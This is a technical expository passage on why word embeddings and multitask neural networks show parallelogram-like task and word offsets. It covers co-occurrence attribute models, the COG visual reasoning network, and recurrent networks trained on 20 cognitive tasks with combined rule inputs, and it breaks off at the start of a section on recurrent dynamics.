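Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, model a word as a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not, feminine or masculine, and noun or adjective. Each attribute has the value +1 or −1, so d attributes give 2^d possible words. They assume that attributes affect co-occurrence independently. Having the same value for an attribute multiplies the probability that two words occur together by one factor, and having different values multiplies it by another, whatever their other attributes are. The ratio M(i, j) = P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm, the PMI, is a sum with one term per attribute.

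Take four words with two attributes, royalty (s1) and gender (s2), and let

log M(i, j) = J1 s1 s1′ + J2 s2 s2′

where the primed attributes belong to word j, and J1 and J2 say how strongly each attribute affects co-occurrence. (A constant that makes the probabilities add up would contribute equally to all the words and cancel from every offset.) If each word has the vector (√J1 s1, √J2 s2), the dot products reproduce log M exactly. Changing the gender changes only the second coordinate, by 2√J2, for commoners and royals alike. The four words form a rectangle and the interaction is zero.

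Factorizing M itself gives a different result. With J1 = 1 and J2 = 0.5, taking the exponential of log M and expanding gives

M(i, j) ≈ 1.74 + 1.33 s1 s1′ + 0.80 s2 s2′ + 0.61 (s1 s2)(s1′ s2′)

The last term comes from multiplying the royalty factor by the gender factor. It adds a coordinate that depends on the product s1s2, which is +1 for "man" and "queen" and −1 for "woman" and "king".

| Word | (s1, s2) | Vector from log M | Vector from M, without the constant |
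|---|---|---|---|
| man | (−1, −1) | (−1, −0.71) | (−1.15, −0.90, 0.78) |
| woman | (−1, +1) | (−1, 0.71) | (−1.15, 0.90, −0.78) |
| king | (+1, −1) | (1, −0.71) | (1.15, −0.90, −0.78) |
| queen | (+1, +1) | (1, 0.71) | (1.15, 0.90, 0.78) |

The cosine between the two royalty offsets falls from 1 to 0.37, and that between the two gender offsets from 1 to 0.14. The sum king − man + woman is now farther from "queen" (3.13) than from "king" (2.38) or "woman" (2.78), so the analogy only works if we exclude the question words. The logarithm removes the interaction here because it turns a product of attribute effects into a sum.

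### Four observations

With more attributes, the same calculation uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a word-by-word table assigns one number to each word, and the table is a sum of terms, one for each eigenvector, weighted by its eigenvalue. Keeping the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives word vectors with K dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues show that for log M, all the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are combinations of the d attributes and a constant. M also has eigenvectors for products of two or more attributes. Eight attributes give 256 words, so M can have up to 256 eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, while log M has at most nine.

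They set out to explain four findings about real text. One is that the top eigenvectors of M already separate words by meaning. In the model, each product pattern has a smaller eigenvalue than the attributes it combines. In the four-word example, royalty has a weight of 0.76 relative to the constant, gender has 0.46, and their product pattern has 0.76 × 0.46, or 0.35. The strongest patterns after the constant therefore tend to be single attributes.

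Analogy accuracy also rises with the number of dimensions, then levels off. In the example, the first dimension from log M separates royals from commoners but leaves "king" and "queen" at the same point. The second dimension separates them, and no further dimensions are needed. In the model with eight equally common attributes, accuracy with log M reaches 100% at eight dimensions.

The third finding, that log M does better than M, depends on how unequal the attributes are. If their weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the two strong attributes has a weight of 0.72. This interaction enters the word vectors before the weak attribute does, so any vectors that include all three attributes also include an interaction. If the attributes are about equally strong, M can do as well as log M, but only when the number of dimensions takes in complete groups of patterns. In Wikipedia, the eigenvalues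 are broadly spread, and log M produced better vectors than M.

The fourth finding is that word2vec keeps most of its accuracy on semantic analogies even when the two words of a pair never appear in the same training sentence. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) took a web corpus of more than two billion words, deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair from a given relation, such as "king" and "queen" or "Lisbon" and "Portugal", and retrained word2vec. Average accuracy on the six semantic relations of the 2013 test fell from 51.9% to 43.7%.

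The four-word example shows how this can happen. If log M is set to 0 (chance level) for king–queen and man–woman, the weights of royalty and gender change from 1 and 0.5 to 0.875 and 0.625, and an interaction appears with a weight of 0.125. The interaction distorts the parallelogram in three dimensions, but it drops out in two, making the parallelogram exact again. "King" and "queen" still differ in gender because they co-occur differently with "man" and "woman".

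The deletion matters even less in a larger vocabulary. With ten attributes there are 1,024 words, and each loses its link to one other word, while its gender still affects its links to all the rest. Korchinski and colleagues prove that the disturbance becomes negligible as the number of attributes grows, as long as no two attributes are equally strong. When they repeated the experiment on Wikipedia's co-occurrence table, accuracy fell only slightly.

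The same reasoning applies to noise, because the eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, while those of random noise grow only with the square root of that number. In a model with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues added noise and kept a random 15% of the words, which removed over 97% of the table. Analogies still worked very well with 12 or more dimensions, until there were so many dimensions that noise patterns dominated.

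The deletion that Chiang and colleagues tested reduced accuracy unevenly, from 91% to 85% on family relations and from 49% to 31% on world capitals. Afterward, the top answers to "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to what?" were Barcelona and Valencia, with Madrid fifth. This pattern makes sense if many words carry gender but few distinguish Madrid from Barcelona. The model's proof relies on every attribute affecting the whole vocabulary, which poorly describes facts about a single country. Some of the remaining accuracy may also reflect plain similarity between words, given the analogy test's known weaknesses.

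### Where the explanation stops

The ratio condition holds exactly in the noiseless model because Korchinski and colleagues assume that attributes act independently. They derive how the parallelogram depends on the logarithm and the number of dimensions, and why it is so hard to destroy. Why real words should behave like bundles of independent attributes remains an open question. Removing words at random also keeps the attributes nearly uncorrelated, whereas the gaps in a real vocabulary are systematic. The exact model has cosines of 1 between matching offsets, far above those Fournier and colleagues measured in word2vec. It explains the shared direction but not the large part of each offset that is specific to a word pair. Korchinski and colleagues name words with several senses, such as "bank", as one complication.

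Some attributes have more than two values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies months, years and places, whose names co-occur more often the closer they are in time or space. For months, it proves that this pattern produces a circle. The step from January to February then points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so "one month later" has no common offset even though the arrangement is regular. Removing all co-occurrences between months from the table left the circle largely intact, because words such as "ski" and "beach" still carry information about the season. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to categories arranged in a tree, where co-occurrence depends on the distance between two words along the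 branches. Words that fail a parallelogram test may therefore still be arranged in another regular shape.

Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted circle inside large language models, which suggests that pair counts influence the geometry there too. But their proofs cover only word vectors, whereas a language model's activity depends on context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain.

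The co-occurrence explanation applies even less well to a network that performs tasks. "Delayed Go" and "Anti" are tasks, not words in a text, so there are no co-occurrence counts for their task means to factorize. The means summarize computations, and training rewards correct responses but sets no target for the dot product between two tasks' means. If the offsets between such tasks are parallel, the cause must be what the tasks require the network to compute and how it learns to compute it.

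## A visual reasoning network and its direction from shape to color

Yang, Ganichev and colleagues (2018) borrowed an idea from word2vec and looked for shared offsets in a network that answers questions about short sequences of images. These offsets would be directions in the network's activity that correspond to "common sub-problems across tasks". They found one, which leads from tasks about shape to the matching tasks about color. Their networks could also often perform a task that had been left out of training. They did not test whether the direction explains this ability, and the direction itself may have a simpler explanation.

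### Tasks built from eight operators

Their data set, COG, pairs an English instruction with a sequence of images and a correct answer for each image. The images contain simple objects in 19 colors and 33 shapes, including the lower-case letters. Each answer is a word or a location to point to. In the standard version, each sequence has four images, and an instruction can refer to objects from up to three images earlier.

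A program assembles every task from eight operators. Select finds objects by color, shape, position or time. GetColor, GetShape and GetLoc return an object's color, shape and location. Exist checks whether Select found anything, Equal compares two attributes, And combines two true-or-false results, and Switch uses such a result to choose between two sub-tasks. The operators form a graph, in which the output of one is the input of the next. In a task that checks for a red circle, for example, Select finds the red circles in the current image and passes them to Exist. The program also writes the instruction, "exist now red circle". COG has 44 such graphs with 2 to 11 operators each, and filling in colors, shapes and times gives more than two trillion possible questions.

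Many of the COG tasks come in pairs, such as GetShape and GetColor, or CompareShape and CompareColor. *Transfer Learning in Visual and Relational Reasoning* (Jayram, Marois and colleagues, 2019) lists nine such pairs among the tasks with verbal answers, and the pointing tasks add eight more. This gives 17 Shape-to-Color offsets to compare.

### The controller

The network has a visual part, a part that processes the instruction, a spatial memory that produces the pointing answers, and a controller that coordinates the rest. The controller is a recurrent network, and the task means are computed from its activity. It takes several "pondering" steps for each image. The most accurate network used five, so a sequence of four images yields 20 activation vectors.

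A separate recurrent network first turns each word of the instruction into a vector that also depends on the surrounding words. At every pondering step, the controller computes a query. It then receives an average of the word vectors, weighted toward those that match the query, together with visual information and the output of the spatial memory. The controller's output determines which visual features and locations the visual part emphasizes.

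Yang and colleagues show this process for a question from CLEVR, an older data set of questions about still images. The question required finding the color of one object and then checking something about a second. The first object's color, yellow, appeared among the network's outputs partway through, before the final answer, "yes". Training had used only the output at the last step, so the network had not been directly trained to produce the intermediate result. This is a single example, but it suggests that different steps can deal with different sub-problems.

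### The direction in the figure

To get one point per task, Yang and colleagues average the activity of each controller unit:

vᵢ(j) = average of rᵢ,ₜ(u) over all inputs u of task j and all pondering steps t

Here rᵢ,ₜ(u) is the activity of unit i at step t, and an input u consists of an instruction and its images. The values vᵢ(j) for all units together form the task mean. The formula in the paper's appendix also averages over the tasks, which would leave only one point, but the figure's caption makes clear that each task has its own mean. A companion analysis used 256 inputs per task to measure how much each unit's activity varies within a task.

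This average merges the 20 steps, so it can't show whether two tasks differ while the network searches for an object or only when it answers.

The figure plots the means of six tasks on their first two principal components. Moving along the second component turns a Shape task into the matching Color task, and Yang and colleagues describe this as a shared direction.

Such a plot could hide a sizable interaction, like the plot in the worked example with four tasks, because it shows only two of the five dimensions that six points can span. Six tasks contain at most three Shape and Color pairs. If three pairs were perfectly additive, their means would need only three dimensions: one for the change from shape to color, and two for the differences between the three underlying tasks. Any interaction would add up to two more.

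Yang and colleagues report no cosines between the offsets, no prediction error and no comparison with shuffled labels. They also don't explain how they chose the six tasks. There are 680 ways to pick three of the 17 pairs, and some will look more regular than others by chance. They call the analysis preliminary and the figure an example, which is reasonable for the last page of a paper about a new data set. But they only partly answer the basic question of whether the offsets are parallel.

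### Instructions, images and answers

Even if the offsets are parallel, they might reflect little more than the wording of the instructions. The controller receives a weighted average of the instruction's word vectors at every step. If the Color instructions all contain a word that the Shape instructions lack, that word will shift the controller's input in a similar direction in every pair, and the task means will probably shift in similar directions too. This could happen even if the controller then processed each task differently.

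The objection has limited force because the instruction specifies the task, so any difference in how the controller handles two tasks has to start with a difference in the words. The open question is whether training produced a direction that is more general than the words and that the rest of the network uses.

COG's own tasks could help to separate these possibilities. An instruction to report an object's color has to identify the object in some other way, as in "the color of the circle", while the matching Shape instruction might name a color, as in "the shape of the red object". In tasks that only require finding an object, the Color instruction names a color ("point to the red object") and the Shape instruction names a shape ("point to the circle"). If the offset mostly reflected color names in the instruction, it should therefore point in opposite directions for the two kinds of task.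 If it represented the attribute to report, it should appear in the reporting tasks and be weak or absent in the finding tasks.

The images are also a problem, because COG doesn't use the same ones for different tasks. The program first picks the correct answers, to keep them balanced, and then works backward through the graph to build images that fit. If the answer to "exist now red circle" should be false, it adds an object that is red or a circle but not both, so that the network can't succeed by counting objects. When the answer is true, CompareShape needs two objects of the same shape and CompareColor needs two of the same color. The offset between these two tasks will include some of this difference in the images.

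GetShape and GetColor also have different answers. The controller produces the verbal answers too, so part of the offset may just be the difference between preparing to output "circle" and preparing to output "red". The Compare tasks avoid this problem because the answer is true or false whether they compare shape or color. An offset that carried over from the Get tasks to the Compare tasks would therefore be more convincing.

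### Tasks left out of training

The evidence on generalization is much more extensive. Yang and colleagues trained 440 networks in 44 groups of ten. Each group learned 43 of the 44 tasks and was tested on the remaining one. Accuracy averaged 85.4% on the left-out task, compared with 95.7% on the trained tasks and 26.7% by chance.

These averages use the best of the ten networks for each task, which inflates them. If the ten accuracies were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best would on average be almost 8 points above the mean. The 95.7% average for trained tasks is probably too high for the same reason, since the best single network trained on all 44 tasks achieved only 93.7%. Fifty networks trained on all 44 tasks with identical settings averaged 90.6%. So the 85.4% average for left-out tasks shows that some networks can perform most of these tasks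 well, but a typical network will do worse. Still, choosing the best network probably doesn't explain the whole gap of nearly 59 points between accuracy on left-out tasks and chance.

The left-out task is also always fairly similar to the trained ones. When CompareColor is missing, the network still learns CompareShape, GetColor and AndCompareColor, so it has practiced every operator and every kind of answer. Practice with the kind of answer matters. When Jayram and colleagues left all counting questions out of training on CLEVR, accuracy on these questions fell to zero, because no other training question had a number as its answer.

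Jayram and colleagues also found that COG tasks help each other during training. Their network reached 58.6% on a group of comparison tasks when it trained on that group alone, and 92.3% when it also trained on simpler tasks. This suggests that the network learned something from the simpler tasks that it could use for comparisons. It is not a test on left-out tasks, since the comparison tasks were part of the training both times.

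Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *On the generalization capacity of neural networks during generic multimodal reasoning*, studied tasks that differed more from the training tasks. They rebuilt COG with symbols in place of images and trained several types of small networks from scratch.

| What was new in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A known operator paired with an object it had not occurred with | Over 78% for all networks, over 97% for the best two (chance: about 33%) |
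| A new combination of known operators in a task with one condition | 65.7% for the best network |
| Tasks with more levels of conditions than any in training | At or below chance for all networks |

The original COG tasks contain at most one Switch, so the test with 43 tasks does not cover longer chains of conditions. Ito and colleagues suggest that putting known parts into a familiar structure is easier than building a new one. An additive code for tasks would fit that pattern, since C + (B − A) only fills in the missing corner of a grid whose other corners the network has already learned. But Ito and colleagues did not measure task offsets, so this is only an analogy.

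Yang and colleagues also did not connect the offset to generalization. They did not check whether, in networks never trained on a task, that task's mean fell where the other tasks would predict, or whether networks with more parallel offsets did better. The network could also generalize without any simple relation between the tasks' averages over all steps. If the controller retrieves "color" at one step and "equal" at another, it could carry out a new sequence of familiar operations. Even a perfectly additive representation may not be enough, because the later parts of the network also have to respond correctly to the new combination. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) start from the observation that representations with a compositional structure support generalization, but that it remains unclear when they are sufficient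 for it.

### Experiments that would decide

Yang and colleagues published their data set and code, so many of the missing tests would be easy to run. The obvious first step is to compute all 17 offsets in the full space of controller activity, with shuffled pairs for comparison. The 17 pairs have 34 task means. An additive description needs 18 vectors to produce them, which leaves 16 independent vectors for the test, compared with only two when there are three pairs.

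One could run the same analysis on an untrained network to find out how much the instructions contribute. Any parallel offsets there would have to come from the inputs and the architecture. A stricter test would replace each task's wording with its own arbitrary code word and keep the code words' vectors fixed at random values during training. GetColor and CompareColor would then share no word for color, so a shared direction between them would be much harder to attribute to wording. Both tasks in a pair should also use the same images where possible.

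Testing whether the network uses the direction requires an intervention. One could estimate the offset from the comparison tasks, add it to the controller's activity while the instruction asks for a shape, and see whether the network answers with a color. The instruction must identify the object by position and not name any color, because the network could simply repeat it. One may also have to add the offset at every pondering step, because the instruction enters the controller again at each step and could undo a single change.

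The link to generalization needs the networks that trained on 43 tasks. For a network that never learned CompareColor, the prediction is

CompareColor ≈ CompareShape + (GetColor − GetShape)

One can then give the network CompareColor instructions, compute the actual mean and measure its distance from the prediction. The ten networks in each group differ only in their training runs, so they can be compared directly. If the offset matters for generalization, the networks with the smallest distances should tend to be the most accurate on the left-out task. A correlation could still have a common cause, such as some networks having learned all their tasks better. So the last step would be to move a poorly performing network's activity toward the predicted point and see whether its answers improve.

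## A recurrent network trained on 20 cognitive tasks

The instructions in COG share words, so parallel offsets in that network might come from the wording alone. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, avoided this problem by training recurrent networks in which each of the 20 tasks has its own input unit. They found two parallelograms among the task means. They also combined the inputs for three tasks to test whether the network would perform a fourth. This worked for two sets of tasks and failed for another. A preprint by Yang, Song and colleagues (2017), *Clustering and compositionality of task representations in a neural network*, reported the two successes but not the failure.

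### One input unit per task

The main networks have 256 recurrent units. At each step, which stands for 20 milliseconds, a unit keeps 80% of its previous activity and adds 20% of a newly computed value:

r(t) = 0.8 r(t − 1) + 0.2 f(W_rec r(t − 1) + W_in u(t) + b)

Here r is the activation vector, u is the external input, W_rec and W_in contain the connection weights, and b is a constant. The softplus function, f(x) = log(1 + eˣ), keeps activity above zero. The networks also have a little noise. Networks with 128 to 512 units gave similar results.

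The external input consists of 85 numbers. One is a fixation signal, and the network must withhold its response while it is on. Another 64 encode the stimuli in two rings of 32 units. Each ring represents one modality, such as the direction of motion or a color on a color wheel, and a stimulus at 90 degrees mainly activates the units near 90 degrees.

The remaining 20 numbers are the rule inputs. The one for the current task is 1 throughout the trial and the others are 0 (a one-hot code). All pairs of these codes are equally far apart, so the input doesn't indicate that Delayed Go is more closely related to Go than to any other task. Researchers still use this kind of input, for example in a set of 15 tasks in the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated data for testing models of neural activity.

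The network responds through a ring of 32 output units for directions and one output unit for fixation. A trial counts as correct if the network holds fixation when it should and then points within 36 degrees of the target. A random direction would fall within that range 20% of the time. Training mixes all the tasks in random order and adjusts every connection.

### The tasks

Twelve of the 20 tasks matter for the parallelograms.

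| Task | What the network receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Go | One stimulus, then the end of the fixation signal | Toward the stimulus |
| Anti | The same as in Go | In the opposite direction |
| Delayed Go, Delayed Anti | A brief stimulus, a gap of 0.2 to 1.6 seconds, then the end of the fixation signal | As in Go or Anti, but from memory |
| Context 1, Context 2 | Two stimuli at the same time, each in both modalities | Toward the stimulus that is stronger in modality 1 (Context 1) or modality 2 (Context 2) |
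| Delayed Context 1, Delayed Context 2 | Two such stimuli, one after the other, with a gap between them | As in Context 1 or Context 2 |
| Match-to-sample, non-match-to-sample | Two stimuli with a gap between them | Toward the second stimulus if the two directions are the same (match) or different (non-match), otherwise none |
| Match-to-category, non-match-to-category | Two stimuli with a gap between them | The same, but comparing which half of the circle each stimulus is in |

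Two of the other eight tasks are versions of Go and Anti in which the network responds as soon as the stimulus appears. The other six are additional decision tasks, three of which have a gap between the stimuli.

The context tasks were the hardest to train. A network can reach about 75% accuracy by adding up both modalities and ignoring the rule, and many networks would have stopped improving at that point. Context 1 and Context 2 therefore appeared five times as often as the other tasks.

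### A mean taken before the delay begins

The task mean is the activation vector at the last moment of the first stimulus, averaged over all stimulus conditions. The COG analysis instead averaged over all processing steps. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues chose this moment because activity has largely settled by then and should reflect how the network is processing the stimulus for later use.

Averaging over stimuli removes the stimulus direction. In Go, a stimulus at 90 degrees activates a different set of units from one at 270 degrees, but the mean includes both equally. The offset from Go to Anti therefore shows which units are more or less active on average in Anti than in Go. It can't represent "turn by 180 degrees" as a movement around the ring.

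When activity is measured, Go and Delayed Go have the same kind of input except for the rule, with the fixation signal on and one stimulus visible. This is a much better match than in COG, where the images differed between tasks. But the stimulus is still visible, so the delay hasn't started. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues write that the delay offset "presumably" reflects working memory. At this point it can only reflect preparation for the delay, such as storing the stimulus in a form that will last after it disappears, or the effect of a different rule input. The timing also differs slightly. During training, the Go stimulus lasts between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds before the response, whereas the Delayed Go stimulus is brief. If the activity hasn't fully settled, this difference would add a similar component to the delay offsets for Go and Anti, making them look more parallel.

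Among the context tasks, Context 1 and Context 2 use the same stimuli, so the offset between them comes from the rule. The offset between Context 1 and Delayed Context 1 also reflects different inputs, because the network sees two stimuli in Context 1 but has seen only the first of them in Delayed Context 1. The change of context is therefore the more informative offset, and the paper emphasizes it.

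### What the two parallelograms establish

The offset from Go to Delayed Go is very similar to the offset from Anti to Delayed Anti on the first two principal components. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues show this for one network and for 20 separately trained networks overlaid. The offset from Context 1 to Context 2 also resembles the offset from Delayed Context 1 to Delayed Context 2 in 40 networks.

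Before overlaying the networks' plots, they rotate and reflect each one. The four means lie close to the corners of a square, so the two components have nearly equal variance. The software may therefore return them in any orientation, and the square's angle can differ between networks. The rotation puts Go on the right half of the horizontal axis, and the reflection puts Delayed Go below that axis.

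Neither step changes any distance or angle, so they can't turn an irregular shape into a parallelogram. They do make the networks look more alike, because they always put Go on the same line. Delayed Anti is the informative point, because the rotation doesn't force it to lie where an exact parallelogram requires. Since the plots are centered on the average of the four means, that position is directly opposite Go and equally far from the center.

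The results for the context tasks are less clear. Yang, Song and colleagues wrote in the preprint that these means "do not form a square", so they only reflected them. In the 2019 paper, they describe every set as close to a square and rotate them all. Both descriptions are compatible with additive offsets, which require only a parallelogram.

As in the worked example with four tasks, the plot of a plane fitted to four points can show an exact square even if there is an interaction on the third component. That component has no more variance than either of the other two, so the interaction can't be larger than the effect of either factor, and the cosine between the two offsets in the full space is between 0 and 1.

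The share of the variance that the plot contains would narrow this down. If that share is s, the cosine is

(3s − 2) / (2 − s)

If the square accounts for 90% of the variance, the cosine between the offsets is 0.64. At 80% it is 0.33, and at two thirds the offsets are at right angles. The paper doesn't report the share. The captions of its 12 supplementary figures describe more plots on two components, but no cosine or prediction error in the full 256 dimensions. These measures would be easy to compute, since the paper's code repository, *MultiTask Network*, provides 20 trained networks.

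The main strength of this evidence is the number of networks. Random points have a one-in-three chance of forming a parallelogram, but the chance of ten networks all showing one by luck is about 1 in 59,000. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues describe the result as robust across networks, so luck is a poor explanation. Repeating the result doesn't measure the size of the interaction, however, because every network could have the same hidden third component.

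The 20 tasks would also allow a larger test. Five decision tasks come with and without a gap between the stimuli, which gives ten means. An additive description needs six vectors to produce these means, leaving four independent vectors for the test. The five tasks contain ten possible parallelograms, and the paper shows one. The choice is defensible because some of the other tasks present stimuli in different modalities, so their offsets would partly measure the stimuli. But it is unclear whether this parallelogram is typical, or whether the offset for adding a delay to Go has anything in common with the offset for separating two stimuli in time, even though both delayed tasks require memory.

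### Which units produce the offsets

The rule input can produce an offset by switching groups of units on or off. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues identified such groups for the context tasks in one network by measuring how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in Context 1 and in Context 2. They found three main groups. One responded almost only in Context 1, another almost only in Context 2, and the third about equally in both. Disabling the Context 1 group made the network fail at Context 1 but didn't impair its performance on the other decision tasks. Disabling the shared group impaired performance on all the decision tasks.

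This is because each context's rule input strongly inhibits the other context's group. Each group receives the stimuli and passes its result to the shared group, which makes the decision. So the offset from Context 1 to Context 2 consists largely of the Context 1 group becoming inactive and the Context 2 group becoming active. If the delayed versions use the same two groups, their offset will be similar.

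Yang, Song and colleagues traced the corresponding circuit for Anti. Some units respond mainly in the Anti tasks, and all three Anti rule inputs excite them. Each of these units receives its strongest input from one direction and sends its strongest output to the opposite direction. Together they inhibit the rest of the network. Without them, the network fails at every Anti task but performs almost all the other tasks as before. The same group therefore reverses the direction with or without a delay, and this kind of reuse could make the offset from Go to Anti similar to the offset from Delayed Go to Delayed Anti.

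The means can be additive without separate groups of units. Rotating the whole activity space makes every unit a mixture of the old ones, so the groups disappear, but the parallelogram stays the same. Separate groups don't guarantee additivity either, because a network could use an entirely separate group for every task.

Whether groups form depends heavily on the function f. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80% of those with softplus or ReLU developed more than five groups, while about 80% of those with functions that level off at high input had only two, the minimum the grouping method allows. Context 1 and Context 2 shared many more of their units when networks learned tasks one after another, with a method that protects connections important for earlier tasks, than when they learned all the tasks together. The parallelograms come from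 softplus networks that learned all the tasks together, so they may not appear in the other networks.

### Adding and subtracting rule inputs

If Delayed Anti is Anti plus a delay, then it might be possible to instruct the network to perform it without using the rule input for Delayed Anti. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues set the rule inputs for Anti and Delayed Go to 1 and the one for Go to −1:

Anti + (Delayed Go − Go)

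With this input, the network performs Delayed Anti well. Similarly, Delayed Context 2 + (Context 1 − Context 2) makes it perform Delayed Context 1 better than any other combination tested. A figure shows the results of 40 networks and the median for each combination, but the text describes the outcome without numbers.

The combinations that failed help explain this success. The network does not perform Delayed Anti when given only the rule input for Anti, so the delay part of the instruction matters. It might not have mattered, since a network that stored every stimulus would need no instruction about delays. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes something similar in 20 networks trained on five decision tasks. After training, the rule input became largely redundant for four of the tasks.

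Anti + Delayed Go, without the subtraction, also failed. If the rule inputs are additive, this sum equals Delayed Anti + Go, so it combines instructions to respond both away from the stimulus and toward it. But the network may also have failed because its total rule input was 2 instead of the usual 1. A better control would be Anti + (Go − Delayed Go), which keeps the total at 1 but reverses the offset, like the backward version that Linzen used for word analogies.

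These networks had also learned Delayed Anti during training, with its own rule input, so the combination is a new way to request a familiar task. The Simons Foundation article *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* explains the result by building the rule "wait and go left" from "go left", "wait and go right" and "not go right". It adds that the network manages this "without explicit training", which is true of the combined rule but not of the task itself.

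The intervention also changes the network's input, not its internal activity. Each rule input has one connection to every recurrent unit, so it contributes a fixed vector of 256 weights, w, to the sum inside f. The combined rule contributes

w(Anti) + w(Delayed Go) − w(Go)

If these weights formed an exact parallelogram, the result would be w(Delayed Anti). The recurrent units would then receive exactly what they receive in an ordinary Delayed Anti trial, so the network would have to perform the task just as well. The supplement shows that the weights lie close to a parallelogram, again on two principal components and for 40 networks. This agrees with the behavior, but the two results are too closely linked to count as independent confirmation. The behavior also shows that any remaining interaction in the weights is too small to disrupt the task.

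The result is still notable because the one-hot code doesn't force the weights for Delayed Anti to be near this sum. Training could have found four unrelated vectors. The result also doesn't depend on having one unit per task. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues obtained similar results when each rule was a pattern across 20 rule units, with the patterns for different tasks at right angles to each other.

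Additive input does not guarantee additive activity, because f is nonlinear. Suppose a unit's total input is −2 in Go, 0 in Delayed Go, 0 in Anti and 2 in Delayed Anti, which is exactly additive. After softplus, the four values are 0.13, 0.69, 0.69 and 2.13, so the delay raises the unit's activity by 0.57 in Go but by 1.43 in Anti. The difference between these increases, the interaction, is 0.87, which is larger than the delay's whole effect in Go. If every input were higher by 6, softplus would be nearly linear over this range and the interaction would shrink to 0.01. Recurrent connections can amplify or reduce such differences further. The parallelogram in the task means is therefore a separate finding that doesn't follow from the weights.

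The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if one added the offset between the means of Go and Delayed Go to the network's activity during Anti. The rule input acts continuously, whereas a change in activity would fade unless the recurrent connections sustained it. Under the 80% rule alone, only a third of the change would be left after 100 milliseconds. The rule input for Anti would still be on, and it might push the network back even faster. Later work, such as *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looks for the explanation in how activity develops over time.

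### The matching tasks do not add up

The four matching tasks look like another two-by-two grid. One factor is whether the network compares exact directions or categories, and the other is whether it responds to a match or a non-match. The prediction for match-to-sample is

match-to-category + (non-match-to-sample − non-match-to-category)

The network can't perform match-to-sample with this combined rule input. The supplement also plots the activity and rule weights for these tasks under a heading about their lack of compositionality, and the caption describes the rule weights as not compositional.

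Each network can perform match-to-sample when it receives the rule input for that task, so some vector of weights produces the right behavior. The failure shows only that the sum of the other three vectors does not produce it.

Yang, Joglekar and colleagues don't explain why, so this is conjecture. The labels may suggest shared parts that the network doesn't need to solve the tasks. In match-to-sample, the network should respond toward the second stimulus only if it has the same direction as the first. It can therefore prepare a response toward the first stimulus and carry it out if the second matches. In non-match-to-sample, that direction is the only one in which it should never respond. In the category tasks, switching from match to non-match moves the possible responses from one half of the circle to the other. The switch would therefore change the network's preparation differently for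 directions than for categories, and we wouldn't expect the two offsets to be parallel. Adding a delay, by contrast, changes Go and Anti in much the same way, since the network has to retain one direction in both.

Training may instead produce two separate comparison circuits, one for directions and one for categories. The rule input for a non-match task would then have to reverse the output of whichever circuit that task uses. A vector that reverses the direction circuit's output might not affect the category circuit. One could test this by disabling the units that matter for match-to-sample and checking whether performance on match-to-category also drops.

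The plots of activity may partly reflect when the mean was taken, at the end of the first stimulus, before there was anything to compare. Chaisangmongkon, Swaminathan and colleagues (2017), in *Computing by Robust Transience*, found that recurrent networks trained on match-to-category tasks work by moving between stable and slowly changing states, which an average at one moment can't capture. But timing can't explain the failure in behavior, because the combined rule input was on for the whole trial.

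### Learning a task through its rule input alone

A network that already has all the parts of a new task might need only a new rule input to perform it. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues tested this with smaller networks of 128 ReLU units. They trained 20 networks on Go, Delayed Go and Anti, and another 20 on Context 1, Context 2 and Delayed Context 2, until each was at least 97% accurate. They then trained networks from both groups on Delayed Anti, which completes the first group's parallelogram, or Delayed Context 1, which completes the second group's. Each new task was largely unrelated to what the other group had learned.

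When all connections could change, networks that had practiced related tasks learned the new one substantially faster. These networks could also learn it when only the weights from the rule inputs could change. The new task's rule input has 128 such weights, compared with 16,384 recurrent connections. Because this input is constant, learning amounts to finding a single vector to add to the units' input.

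Unlike the combined rule inputs, this experiment uses a task the network has never practiced. But it requires further training, and the new vector doesn't have to be the sum of the old ones. The paper doesn't report how close the learned weights were to Anti + (Delayed Go − Go), or whether that combination would have worked before any training on Delayed Anti. These networks would have been ideal for that test, because the fourth task could not have influenced the weights for the other three.

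The ability to learn a task through the rule input alone is also limited evidence of shared parts. Networks that had practiced only context tasks eventually learned Delayed Anti this way too, but slowly. A preliminary analysis suggested that they recruited units that happened to receive input from one direction and send output to another. A recurrent network apparently contains enough variety for a new rule input to activate useful units, even when no earlier task required a reversal. The evidence for reuse is therefore the difference in learning speed.

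These networks also never have to work out or remember which task to perform, because the rule input specifies it throughout the trial. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) instead uses one system to infer which computation to perform and another to carry it out.

The claims became more cautious between the two versions of the paper. In 2017, Yang, Song and colleagues concluded that a task "can be correctly instructed by composing instructions for other tasks". In 2019, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned "several, but not all" of the relationships between tasks. Citing the failure on match-to-sample, they considered it unlikely that the networks could combine parts in arbitrary ways, or build combinations out of other combinations, to perform complex new tasks.

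## Later recurrent networks: how an added vector changes the computation

The combined rule Anti + (Delayed Go − Go) made a recurrent network perform Delayed Anti, but the parallelogram among the task means doesn't explain how. Each task mean is a single point, but the network computes by moving from one state to the next. In Delayed Anti, it has to reverse a direction, hold the result through a delay and then respond. To explain why adding rule inputs works, we need to know how a constant input changes this movement.

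### A constant input and a single unit

Consider a unit that excites itself:

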